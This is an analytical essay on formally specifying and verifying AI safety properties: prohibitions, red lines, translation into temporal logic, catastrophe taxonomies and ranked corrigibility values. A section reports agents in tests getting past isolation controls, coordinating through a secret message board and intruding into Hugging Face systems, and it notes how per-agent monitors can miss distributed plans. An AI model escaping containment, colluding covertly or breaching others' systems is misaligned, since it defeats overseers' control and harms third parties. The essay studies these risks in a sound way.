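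### From aircraft to AI agents

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) explains why safety arguments from aviation and nuclear power do not transfer directly to AI. Engineers design an aircraft to a precise specification, but developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Evaluators often have no agreed right answer to judge the model against. A supplier may also update the model without telling the company that uses it.

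Most of these difficulties concern the controller, which Simplex and barrier filters can treat as unknown. A monitor on the inlet valve remains valid regardless of what the AI has learned or who last updated it. The templates therefore transfer well to an AI that runs a physical plant, as long as all the AI's commands pass through the protective equipment.

These protections transfer much less well to an agent that writes emails, negotiates contracts and advises officials. Its most important effects are on what people believe and decide, and we have no way to measure how close people are to being misled. Engineers know the maximum rate at which a tank can fill, but nobody knows the maximum rate at which a message can change opinion. The agent may still have a fallback for some tasks, since not sending an email rarely does damage. But an agent that manages a hospital's operating theatres cannot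 simply stop, and no simple verified program could take over its work.

### Narrow devices

Some dangerous actions require a particular machine, and its manufacturer can build a restriction into it. Dalrymple and colleagues also include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens among their early projects. Such a synthesiser contains an interlock that blocks any requested sequence on a prohibited list. A verifier can check the machine's response to every request without a model of disease. The guarantee covers only the listed pathogens, so biologists have to keep the list up to date.

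Dalrymple and colleagues also describe a more ambitious version, in which an AI would judge whether the risk of a sequence being used harmfully stays below a conservative bound, while still accepting sequences that are good for human health. This specification covers dangers that nobody has listed, but it requires a world model of how molecular structure relates to disease. It is far harder to achieve than the simpler version, although both aim to keep the same machine from making something deadly.

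Geofenced chips, which are on the same list, run only in permitted locations. They fit the templates well because a chip's location can be measured and not running is usually a safe fallback. Geofencing can help a government enforce rules about where powerful hardware may operate, but it doesn't limit what the chips compute there.

### Proofs about an agent's typed actions

Software agents act through a *framework*, ordinary code that turns a model's output into actions. The framework can offer a fixed list of *typed actions*, such as "read this file" or "call this tool", each with defined arguments. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves properties of the framework. The proofs assume nothing about the model, which may request any listed action at any time. Moon and Varshney compare this to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop under gravity when active control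 fails. Xiao and colleagues' monitor also checks an agent's tool calls, but Moon and Varshney prove in advance that the checking code is correct.

Expressible properties have the form Π(s, a, e, s′), where s is the state before the step, a the requested action, e the effect the framework produces, and s′ the state afterwards. A rejected action produces no effect. For the station, Π could require every pump command to go to one of the home district's pumps. The guarantee applies to effects that pass through the verified interface.

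Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a small agent framework, using an interface with four kinds of action. They proved that the agent reads files only inside its workspace, calls only approved tools and stays within a maximum number of steps. Language models wrote the formal specifications and proofs, and Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, checked them. In four runs on two example programs, every final proof succeeded, and checking each part took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. Moon and Varshney believe this is the first such verification of an agent framework.

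The standard template for properties did not fit one of the programs in the runs. When the language models could see that program's code, they left the relevant part of the template empty, so the property was true whatever the agent did. Dafny accepted the specification, and it passed three automatic tests of its quality. Moon and Varshney conclude that the method needs a further check that each property applies to something the agent can do.

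The proofs are encouragingly fast, but most commercial agents have far more than four kinds of action. Moon and Varshney expect strong guarantees only where the framework's designers keep the interface narrow. They also exclude truthfulness, deception and manipulation, because these depend on the meaning of what the model writes. A proof of this kind could guarantee that the station's controller sends its monthly report only to the council, but not that the report is true.

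## Is forbidding harm easier to specify than stating goals?

A rule about who may receive the controller's monthly report is easy to formalise, but a rule against false reports is not. Both are prohibitions, so the difference in difficulty must come from something else. This matters for Dalrymple's plan, which relies on finding prohibitions that people can write down. In December 2022, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, he stated that hope as the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis*. It asserts that there is a set of features of finite trajectories in the world model, each with a value of 0 or less, such that

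- people can understand the features;
- if all of them are near 0, we can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable, meaning roughly that humanity neither dies out nor permanently loses its future;
- technologies within the reach of science can, with high probability, bring all of them to 0.

For the station, one feature could be minus the number of households that received contaminated water, and another could be minus the number of hours the controller ran a neighbour's pumps. Dalrymple sets no limit on the number of features. Even if people can write them down and a system can keep them near 0, that may not prevent every catastrophe.

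A footnote makes the hypothesis less purely about prohibition than its name suggests. For a fixed period after deployment, while the AI builds planetary-scale infrastructure, only the effects of its own actions on the features would count. After that, the features themselves seem to have to be near 0, whoever is responsible. If one feature counts killings, the AI at first only has to refrain from killing, but later it has to stop people from killing one another, which is a goal.

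### What a prohibition can leave out

Dalrymple is looking for a property Q that lies between two extremes:

all principles that humanity would endorse on full reflection ⇒ Q ⇒ don't kill everyone.

Here A ⇒ B means that every trajectory satisfying A also satisfies B. The extremes are very far apart, so Q could be much simpler than a full account of human values.

A prohibition is easier to specify partly because it doesn't rank acceptable outcomes. A council may have to compare 22 or more pairs of plans to rank ten plans for a reservoir, but it needs only ten judgements to mark each one as acceptable or unacceptable. Prohibitions probably help more by making agreement easier, since councillors who would never agree on the best plan may all reject one that would flood a village.

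Learning people's goals from their behaviour is also hard. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even unlimited data from most sources would fit several reward functions. For example, a resident who never waters her garden at noon may want to save water, or she may be at work.

A prohibition can also be stricter than necessary. In Dalrymple's example, someone who knows nothing about music can protect an audience's hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a brief louder passage may do no damage. The example works because scientists already know which physical quantity damages the ear. Nobody has found a similar quantity for most of the ways an AI could harm a society.

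Dalrymple and colleagues describe an extreme sufficient condition for safety: the AI has no incentive to influence the outside world or learn anything about it. Such an AI might be very safe, but it couldn't do work that requires monitoring and controlling equipment, such as running a pumping station.

If engineers forbid too much, the verifier finds no acceptable policy and nobody deploys the system. Dalrymple expects that if any of his hypotheses is false, people will find out before deployment, so the result will be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That is plausible if the prohibitions are too strict, but not if the engineers have forgotten a danger, because leaving out a prohibition doesn't make the proof any harder.

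### Red lines

Stuart Russell wants to begin with a few separate prohibitions, which he calls *red lines*. In *AI: What If We Succeed?* (2024), he argued that "safe" is too general a word to define, since its meaning depends on context and culture. But some behaviour is so clearly unsafe that people can define it reasonably well. His examples are AI systems that copy themselves without permission, break into other computer systems, or advise terrorists on building biological weapons. Ideally, a red line is clear enough for software to detect violations.

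Russell thinks developers should have to prove in advance that their systems won't cross these lines, just as makers of medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants must show that their products are safe. Developers object that nobody can give such assurances about current AI. Russell replies that this is a result of the technology they chose. He imagines an aviation industry that breeds ever larger birds to carry passengers, and lobbies to abolish the regulator's rules when the regulator notes that the birds keep eating the passengers.

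This is a good argument about who should bear the burden of proof, since the public didn't choose the design. But it doesn't supply the definitions a proof needs. A developer can't prove that a chatbot never advises terrorists until someone defines which answers count as advice. Until then, the requirement would effectively ban general-purpose chatbots. Russell would probably accept that, because he wants developers to build AI from components they understand.

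Russell and eight colleagues proposed nine candidate red lines in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025). They want a red line to be clear, obviously justified and the same everywhere. The table shows what a verifier would need to know to check six of the nine.

| Red line | Information needed |
|---|---|
| No self-replication | Which programs count as copies, and where they are running |
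| No breaking into computer systems | Who has permission to use each system |
| No impersonating a human | Whether the system disclosed that it is an AI |
| No advice on weapons of mass destruction | What the user intends and already knows |
| No defamation | Whether a statement is false and damaging, and which country's law applies |
| No discrimination | Which groups the law protects in this setting |

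Engineers can keep records of copies, permissions and disclosures. Russell and his colleagues concede that weapons advice, defamation and discrimination don't fully meet their own criteria. Even self-replication has to be defined with some care, since agents routinely start helpers that may run on the same model.

Interest in red lines has since grown. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes a closed meeting where 76 experts from 16 countries worked to identify unacceptable risks. The organisation had helped launch the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025. The call names dangers including engineered pandemics and large-scale manipulation of individuals. A specification against manipulation would be far harder to write than one against self-replication.

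### The concepts behind "no catastrophe"

A rule that nobody may die as a result of the AI's actions requires definitions of a person, a death and a result, and a description of a good future needs the same concepts. Dalrymple accepts that the absence of catastrophe is hard to specify. He thinks most of the difficulty is in connecting human concepts to the physical mechanisms through which an AI acts, and he hopes AI can do much of that work.

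A commenter on Dalrymple's plan proposed a harder case, in which tiny robots take the whole world apart, record how it was and use the recordings in a vast computation. Whether this is a catastrophe depends on the moral value of the computation, for example on whether it contains people living good lives. A specification that had to judge this correctly would need a theory of minds, but one that only states a sufficient condition for safety can forbid the scenario for now. The commenter noted that a permanent ban might be a great loss to humanity, but that people can wait if the ban is temporary.

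On Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of specifications, level 6 consists of comprehensive properties that engineers write by hand, with substantial effort. Level 7 fully encodes what humans want, including all questions of taste and of what makes a life go well. Forbidding harm instead of stating goals avoids the step from level 6 to level 7. But a specification that prevents every existential catastrophe would have to be comprehensive, so engineers would still have to do the work of getting from the limited properties of level 3 to level 6.

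Levels 4 and 5 are possible shortcuts. At level 4, the specification is a logical formula, but a neural network that nobody can interpret determines what counts as, say, a person. A capable planner could then search for cases where the network is wrong. At level 5, AI writes the parts of the specification and people audit every part.

Dalrymple and colleagues show that even a simple prohibition can be difficult to specify. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice needs a detailed world model, because the harm depends on what people do with the advice. Engineers could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs.

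A goal is sometimes easier to specify than a ban on harm. A commenter on *An Open Agency Architecture* summarised the plan with a standard thought experiment, in which an AI has to put two strawberries that are identical cell by cell on a plate. The specification also requires that the policy "has no other high-level effect". Biologists could define the strawberries fairly exactly, but the ban on other effects has to cover the rest of the world. Similarly, a goal of 50 litres of water a day for every household is much easier to define than a ban on harming anyone's interests. How easy a requirement is to specify seems to depend less on whether it forbids or demands something than on whether its terms refer to things engineers can measure.

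### Usefulness and feasibility

A controller that stops permanently satisfies most prohibitions, so the council also has to specify how much water it wants. Dalrymple's proposal for Q also requires a minimum of good things, such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living. This prevents a system from satisfying Q by shutting down, but Q then has to define a standard of living and compare it across changes in prices, technology and family size.

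Adding a demand for usefulness can leave no permitted policy at all. Suppose the council requires that

- the yearly risk of contamination is at most 0.01%;
- the controller never commands a neighbour's pump;
- every household receives 50 litres a day, all year.

No controller can meet all three requirements. Hourly repair carries a yearly risk of 0.96%, and a controller that stops to avoid repairs leaves the town without water after 48 hours. If the council relaxes the limit to 1%, repairing every fault meets all three. Each requirement looks reasonable on its own, and we can find the conflict only with a world model.

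The claim that some system can keep all the features near 0 has this problem on a far larger scale. The features would have to rule out existential catastrophe while still allowing an AI powerful enough to protect people from other AI systems. No one has produced such a list, so no one has been able to check whether a system could satisfy it. Dalrymple put the chance that the whole plan would work in time at about 30%.

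There is also little evidence yet that people could understand the list. Dalrymple's post raises the objection that people are bad at judging formal statements even a few hundred lines long. He answers that well-chosen concepts might make the specification surprisingly short, and that at least three people have reviewed every one of the several billion lines of Google's code. But Google also finds errors by running its code, and nobody can test a specification meant to prevent extinction that way. Reviewers may also approve every line without noticing that one is missing.

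Dalrymple also argues that laws have greatly reduced bad behaviour by drawing increasingly formal bright lines. This is a fair argument for explicit rules, but a verifier, unlike a judge, can't refuse to apply the letter of a rule to a case its drafters never imagined.

### Manipulation

Wei Dai's propaganda example is a particularly hard test for the hypothesis. If he is right that specifying manipulation requires first settling what people value or what counts as good reasoning, a specification that forbade manipulation would have to contain the theory of values that prohibitions were supposed to make unnecessary.

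Dalrymple replied that under his design, people never have to judge a superintelligent AI's arguments about right and wrong. The AI submits only a policy and a proof that the policy satisfies the specification. People debate values earlier, while they draft the specification, with help from AI assistants that are no smarter than humans. The world model is also largely agnostic about human behaviour, so the search for a policy can't draw on a detailed account of how people respond to language.

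The reply largely answers the worry that a superintelligent AI will persuade its overseers to accept a bad plan. Some risk remains at the drafting stage, because a human-level assistant can also slant a specification. Dalrymple himself warns that language model output is often untruthful and can't replace understanding the formal text.

The reply is weaker for a policy that is already running. Suppose the controller may send notices to residents, and the world model treats every reaction to a notice as possible. If the specification forbids causing panic, the verifier can't rule out panic for any notice, so it rejects every policy that sends one. Leaving panic out of the specification would let the verifier approve notices that cause it. This agnosticism about reactions makes it hard for the AI to plan manipulation, but it also prevents the verifier from distinguishing harmful messages from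 harmless ones.

A sufficient condition can avoid this problem for a water controller. Without a theory of values, engineers could permit three fixed notices, allow the controller to announce an interruption only when one is scheduled, and forbid all other messages. They couldn't do the same for an AI that advises officials or teaches children, because its job is to change what people believe. Wei Dai's objection therefore seems right about any specification that permits open-ended persuasion but forbids manipulation.

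### Dickson's critique

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) doubts that anyone will soon prove strong guarantees against the most serious threats from AI, whether the specification states goals or prohibitions. He notes that engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They proved that bugs in the code wouldn't make the software fail, but proved nothing about the landing itself. According to one analysis he cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails.

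Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that its products are harmless. He argues that predicting what a new virus would do would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Researchers would also need data on the body's starting state, but a map of just one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. AI as capable as human experts might not help enough, since experts have already spent millions of hours on these problems. Even with a valid proof, buyers would have to inspect the hardware to check that their machine is the one the proof describes.

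A commenter called Dickson's objection a straw man, because a DNA synthesiser that only has to refuse listed pathogens can do so without simulating bodies. That is only partly fair, since the objection applies to Dalrymple and colleagues' more ambitious version, which assesses the risk of any sequence. But Dickson is wrong to suggest that the approach generally aims for a failure rate of zero, since Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an upper bound on the probability of failure.

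Another reply is that the limited use of formal methods so far is some evidence of serious obstacles, but that more powerful adversaries will increase the need for proofs and better mathematical AI will make them easier to find. Proofs have indeed become easier to find, but Dickson's objection is mainly about models and specifications. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, takes a milder position. He likes formal verification and wants it in a broad portfolio of methods, but thinks many papers overstate what it can do.

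Dickson's other main example is misinformation, which is hard to define as well as to model. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, so a ban on false content would not cover it.

### Moral rules for an AI

Some researchers would rather give an AI moral rules to apply for itself. *Deontology* is the family of ethical theories that judge acts at least partly by rules, such as a rule against harming people, rather than only by their results. It looks like a natural choice for AI because it is popular, logicians have formalised parts of it, and many versions strongly prohibit harm.

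In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) argues that an AI that follows deontological rules needn't be safe. An AI can behave immorally without endangering anyone, as an abusive chatbot would if only a few unbothered researchers could talk to it. An AI that follows a respectable moral theory might still sacrifice human lives when the theory recommends it. D'Alessandro also warns against requiring an AI never to cause any harm. Every action affects countless later events, some of them probably harmful, so the rule might permit no action at all.

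Antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to have children, shows how a concern with harm could become dangerous. Antinatalists argue that every life includes some suffering, a child can't consent to being born, and someone who never exists misses nothing. An AI that accepted this argument might conclude that humanity should die out. A strict rule against coercion would still restrain it, but moderate forms of deontology allow an agent to break a rule when enough is at stake.

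When morality and safety conflict over extreme risks, D'Alessandro would put safety first because people can usually reverse a safety measure but not extinction. They also can't be nearly certain that they chose the correct moral rules and that the AI learned and applies them properly. He adds that loyalty to humanity may justify resisting even an AI that is morally better than we are.

These arguments are weaker against the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, despite its name. In Dalrymple's proposal, a verifier checks the AI's policy against features that people chose for safety, so the AI doesn't have to interpret moral rules or agree with them. The verified policy only has to stay within what those features permit, whereas an AI guided by morality has to be able to evaluate almost any act.

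A commenter on *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* doubts that any finite set of rules could ensure existential safety. He sees ethics as a style of behaviour that many theories each describe incompletely. This is reason to doubt that a finite list could capture all of ethics, but Q only has to prevent the worst outcomes.

### From sentences to formulas

Even when people agree on a prohibition, they can make mistakes in formalising it. Suppose the council decides that the station must not pump after a contamination alarm. At least three formulas fit the sentence:

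| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □ (alarm → ¬pump) | No pumping while the alarm is sounding. |
| □ (alarm → (¬pump W clear)) | After an alarm, no pumping until an engineer clears it. |
| □ (alarm → □ ¬pump) | After an alarm, the station never pumps again. |

W means "until, if ever". A program that checks only grammar accepts all three formulas, because all are grammatical. But one lets the station pump dirty water as soon as the alarm stops, and another shuts the station down forever after a single false alarm.

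The evidence so far is discouraging. In the planning benchmark that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, most of the language models' translations had the wrong meaning. People also disagree about how to apply informal terms, as Waghmare and Sufi found when they checked their own labels for reversibility. These studies measure different tasks, and neither tests prohibitions against catastrophe, which have no agreed set of correct answers.

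Recent tools for translating into temporal logic improve on this. *LTLGuard* (2026) forces the output of small language models to follow the grammar of the logic and shows the models relevant examples. Combining the two tended to give the largest gains in accuracy of meaning, and models with the least prior knowledge of temporal logic improved the most. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (2025) still calls translation from ordinary language "an open problem" and notes that existing methods struggle when a sentence refers to the same thing several times, as in "if the pump fails, stop it and don't restart it until a crew has tested it". Accuracy also depends heavily on the amount of training data, and developers have many examples of instructions for robots but hardly any formal definitions of manipulation.

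*SCP-NL2TL* (2026) lets a translator give no answer when its confidence is low, and bounds the rate at which users accept wrong formulas. Such bounds generally assume that new sentences resemble those used to calibrate the method, which is doubtful for a prohibition nobody has formalised before. Small error rates also add up. If one accepted formula in 20 is wrong and the errors are independent, a list of 20 prohibitions has only a 36% chance of being entirely right.

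Dalrymple's 2022 plan includes a way for people to find such errors without reading logic. AI services called *elicitors* would help people express what they want in the formal language. Some would search for scenarios that satisfy the current specification but that people would probably hate. For the council's alarm rule, an elicitor might describe a town whose pumps stay off for years after one faulty reading, and any resident could see that the formula was wrong. The method can only find errors that show up in the world model, and residents have to be able to recognise a bad outcome from its description. They would easily recognise a dry tap as bad, but might see nothing wrong with a population that looks content because an AI has slowly talked it into approving of its situation.

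## Could a few general properties cover AI catastrophes?

A list of prohibitions, even if perfectly formalised, doesn't protect against a catastrophe it leaves out. One way to test whether a short list could be enough is to check it against each known danger. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the emerging risks of general-purpose AI into eight types, but doesn't claim that all eight would be catastrophic. Its chapter on loss of control concentrates on AI systems that actively undermine human control. It mostly leaves aside passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI until they no longer control much themselves.

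*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) describes a passive form on the scale of a civilisation. AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, and people lose their influence over all three without any AI seizing power. The table adds this danger and the concentration of power by lawful means to the eight.

"Yes" means engineers could plausibly write a specification of that kind that an AI system contributing to the danger would violate. "Partly" means the specification covers only some routes to the danger or depends on a disputed definition. "No" means the system could comply fully and still contribute to the danger.

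| Danger | Harm bound | Boundaries | Reversibility | Resources and power | Stopping | Operating limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and other crime with AI-generated content | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Mass persuasion | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Partly |
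| Failure of an AI that runs a vital service | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| AI that escapes human control | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Mass unemployment | Partly | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Loss of personal autonomy | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Lawful concentration of power | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Gradual disempowerment | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | No |

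The harm bound has no "no" entries, but only because people can define harm to include anything. Five of the ten dangers have no "yes" entries. In those five, the damage is a change in what people believe, earn or control, and there is no agreed definition of how much change is too much.

A violation also has to be detected early enough for someone to act, and the world model has to represent everything the specification mentions.

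| Danger | Could people detect a violation in time? | What the world model must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and other crime | Usually after the first victims | Who is speaking, what is true, where money goes |
| Mass persuasion | Doubtful | How messages change beliefs, and which changes are legitimate |
| Cyberattacks | Often, from records of network traffic | Networks, software and permissions |
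| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes when someone orders materials, too late after a release | Users' intentions and skills, and how diseases and poisons spread |
| Failure of a vital service | Yes, if the sensors work | The plant, its sensors and its backup |
| AI that escapes human control | Only while it cannot evade its monitors | Copies of the AI, its access to computers, its overseers |
| Mass unemployment | Yes, though statistics lag | Demand for labour, wages and public support |
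| Loss of personal autonomy | Slowly, through long studies | Skills, habits and what people would choose unaided |
| Lawful concentration of power | Yes, but perhaps not by anyone able to stop it | Courts, armed forces, elections and ownership |
| Gradual disempowerment | Perhaps not | The economy, culture and states, and how they affect one another |

### Mass persuasion

A specification against manipulation has to distinguish it from honest argument, the difficulty Wei Dai raised. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which conversations with an AI lowered belief in a conspiracy theory by 16.5 percentage points, and the effect lasted at least two months. Other experiments found shifts of 9 to 12 points on policy questions. A strict limit on how far an AI may change beliefs would rule out all of these effects, including the drop in conspiracy belief, which most people would welcome.

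Engineers could still limit the size of the shift without judging whether it is justified. Suppose a rule allows a company's assistant to move average opinion on any ballot question by at most one percentage point. No single conversation can violate this rule, so to check compliance the company would have to withhold the assistant's political answers from a random group of users and compare their opinions with everyone else's. Reliably detecting a one-point difference on a yes-or-no question takes about 40,000 people in each group.

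The comparison reveals a shift only after it has happened. In a city with a million voters, a shift of one percentage point is 10,000 votes. Assistants from ten companies could also each stay within the limit but together move opinion by much more.

### Lawful concentration of power

Governments depend on their citizens for taxes and staff, including soldiers and police officers who can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could end this dependence. If AI systems produce most of the wealth and do most of the policing, a government can fund itself and enforce its will without much cooperation from its citizens. They compare this to rentier states, which live off income such as oil revenue and tend to respond less to their citizens' needs.

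Parliament could approve every step of this change. Limiting the AI's own power would not prevent it, because the power belongs to the people who command the AI. Guaranteeing that the AI obeys could make it worse, because the AI would then never refuse an unjust order.

Legislators can write some narrow prohibitions in advance. For example, "no automated unit detains anyone without a warrant from a human judge" is a strict safety property, and a monitor could enforce it. A general rule against concentrating power is much harder to write, because it has to specify how much power is too much. The government that approves the rule may also be the one that would gain if the rule were weak.

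### Compliant systems that do harm together

Suppose 20 districts draw water from a river that carries 1,000 cubic metres an hour, and seawater flows in whenever less than 400 remains. If each district's controller may take up to 40, they can all stay within their limits and still take 800 together, which leaves only 200 and spoils the supply. The districts can prevent this with a joint limit of 600 and a conservation rule that divides it among them.

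The river is an easy case because instruments can measure its flow and one authority can set the joint limit. Kulveit and colleagues argue that whole societies can drift away from human interests while every AI system follows its own specification. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. Companies therefore have an incentive to serve people who earn wages. If AI does the work, that incentive weakens, even if no company breaks a rule.

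If a government taxed the AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them, which would move the problem from the economy to politics. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) makes the related point that gradual loss of control doesn't come from a single agent or defining event. A verifier that checks one system at a time would therefore find nothing wrong.

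These scenarios may not come true, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A specification can rule them out only if someone can define them. Of the six kinds of property, recoverability comes closest to capturing them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as humans losing influence and permanently having no realistic way to restore it. If I is the set of states in which people can still revise the arrangements that govern AI, the requirement is A□ E◇ I, meaning that every reachable state must have a path to I that people can realistically follow.

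Nobody knows how to measure I. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of legislation. Each of these could have an operating limit, but they list finding the dangerous thresholds as an open research question. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework and warns that people may not notice the decline until they have ceded authority.

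### Handing over control willingly

People may also give up control because an AI's help is good. In a clinical study that Bengio and colleagues report, doctors' ability to find tumours without AI had fallen by 6% three months after they began using it. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. A recovery plan that depends on people taking over again therefore becomes less reliable the longer it goes unused.

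*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) formally defines an index of this loss for one person. The index is the value she could have achieved without the adviser minus the value she can expect after relying on it, both measured by her original aims. If a councillor could have achieved 0.8 alone and can now expect 0.6, the index is 0.2. The model leaves out any change in her aims, which matters a great deal here because an adviser could change what she wants until she is glad to let it decide.

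Data from real use have a different gap. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) measures disempowerment in people's conversations with AI assistants, but privacy restrictions limit the analysis to single transcripts, which can't show dependence that builds up over months.

The council could require practice instead of measuring influence. A crew would run the pumps by hand one day a month, and the controller would lose its authority if the crew failed. Bengio and colleagues mention a similar proposal for "reliance drills" in organisations. The rule is easy to check and would preserve the crew's skills, but it can't make the council want to take back control.

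### The break-in at Hugging Face

Bengio and colleagues, using evidence up to late 2025, wrote that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a real cyberattack from start to finish. In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal cybersecurity tests got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were running with reduced safeguards and communicated through unauthorised channels.

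The agents crossed at least three limits, which barred them from reaching the internet, using unapproved channels or entering another company's systems. All three are strict safety properties that engineers could have written down beforehand. Russell and his colleagues had already proposed "No breaking into computer systems" as a red line. OpenAI evidently intended the first limit, since it built controls to enforce it. The failure was therefore in enforcement, and a proof about the agents' environment would have had to cover the infrastructure whose flaws they exploited.

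There was also time to act, since the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* claims that the guardrails on its production systems would have detected the incident as unsafe. This is the company's own judgement after the event, but it suggests the violation was not hard to recognise.

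Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate analysis that focuses on how the agents worked together through a secret message board. OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). A monitor that looks for harmful plans in one agent at a time could miss a plan spread across many agents. A ban on unapproved channels avoids this problem because a single forbidden message violates it.

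### Properties that conflict

Even if a list covered every danger, its entries might conflict. Suppose the controller has to stop by hour 720 and must never leave the station without a working controller. If the backup is out of order at hour 720, the controller has to break one of these rules. If the chance of this is 1%, the probabilities of breaking the two rules add up to at least 1% under any policy, so the council can't limit each to 0.1%.

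A rule that protects boundaries can forbid a rescue. Suppose a district's pump is sending contaminated water to the district's own homes, and its operators don't answer. A neighbouring district's controller could switch the pump off, but the rule forbids it from ever commanding another district's pump. A general exception for emergencies would let the controller take over whenever its world model predicted enough danger. The districts could instead agree in advance that either may send the other's pumps a "stop" command during a confirmed alarm, but this would only cover the emergencies they have thought of.

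Separate risk budgets can also hide the risk of a large disaster. Suppose 1,000 stations each have a 0.1% chance of contamination in a year. If they fail independently, the chance that ten or more fail in the same year is about one in nine million. If they all run the same AI and all the risk comes from one shared fault, there is a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 fail together. In both cases, every station meets its own limit and the expected number of failures is one per year. Distinguishing the two cases requires a limit on the joint risk and a model of what the stations have in common.

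### Nayebi's ranked values

One way to settle conflicts is to rank the properties. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi proposes five scores for an AI that stays open to correction. He wants a small set partly because his earlier work found that alignment faces inherent complexity barriers when there are too many objectives. From highest to lowest priority, the scores reward

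1. deference, which means waiting for a person's approval before acting;
2. keeping the off switch usable;
3. truthfulness, which requires every message to be true;
4. low impact, measured by a version of attainable utility preservation for agents that cannot observe the full state;
5. usefulness at the task, on a bounded scale.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of scores, with weights far enough apart that gains on lower-ranked scores can't make up for a failure on a higher-ranked one. For example, the weights could be 10, 8, 6, 5 and 1, with task usefulness ranging from −1 to 1. Acting without approval changes the deference score from 1 to −1, which lowers the total by 20 points. Truthfulness, low impact and usefulness together could add at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 points.

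Nayebi analyses a one-round game in which an agent can act, switch itself off or wait for approval. He proves that every optimal agent waits, leaves the off switch working, tells the truth and keeps its impact minimal, and pursues its task only within those limits. He also proves that this behaviour neither guarantees a net benefit to people nor is necessary for one, so an obedient agent can do more harm than good.

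To guarantee a benefit, he assumes that the overseer switches the agent off whenever that would be better, and that being switched off is not harmful on average. The second assumption may not hold for a town with a 48-hour reserve tank. A controller can also score well on truthfulness while misleading residents with carefully chosen true statements.

A second theorem covers many rounds, agents that start helpers with the same values, and scores learned with small errors. Its conditions are very restrictive, because they require an agent to discount future rewards more steeply than nearly all useful agents do. Let γ be the discount on rewards one round later, W the largest possible weighted total in a round, and w₄ the weight on low impact. The theorem requires every safety margin to exceed 2Wγ/(1 − γ). One of these margins is smaller than w₄, and W is more than four times w₄, so γ must be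 below 1/9. A reward one round away then counts for less than about 11% of a reward now, and a reward two rounds away for less than about 1.2%.

The theorem's bound on the probability of failure also grows more than ninefold with each added round. For ten rounds, it is more than 400 million times the one-round bound, so the learning errors would have to be extremely small.

Nayebi represents gradual loss of control as a meter from 0 to 1. If none of the listed failures occurs, the probability that the meter passes a level λ within T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/(2T)). Over ten rounds, this bound is about 95% for levels close to 1, which offers almost no reassurance.

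An attacker might also overwrite the agent's values. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can determine, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. He argues that a randomised procedure can feasibly check a fixed number of steps, and can do so while keeping the agent's internal details private. But a procedure that relies on sampled runs can easily miss a violation that has a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring.

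The ranking is a sensible way to decide which property takes priority when two conflict, and the one-round theorem shows that it can work. But all five scores concern one agent and its overseer. If the overseer is a government concentrating power by lawful means, the agent will help it do so once the government approves.

### Can a finite list be enough?

The critic who doubts that any finite set of rules could ensure existential safety also warns that strictly obeying a rule such as "don't interfere with others' boundaries" could produce a dystopia. Nobody has proved that every such set would fail, but the weak rows in the table support the critic's doubt, since engineers can't add a prohibition that nobody knows how to define.

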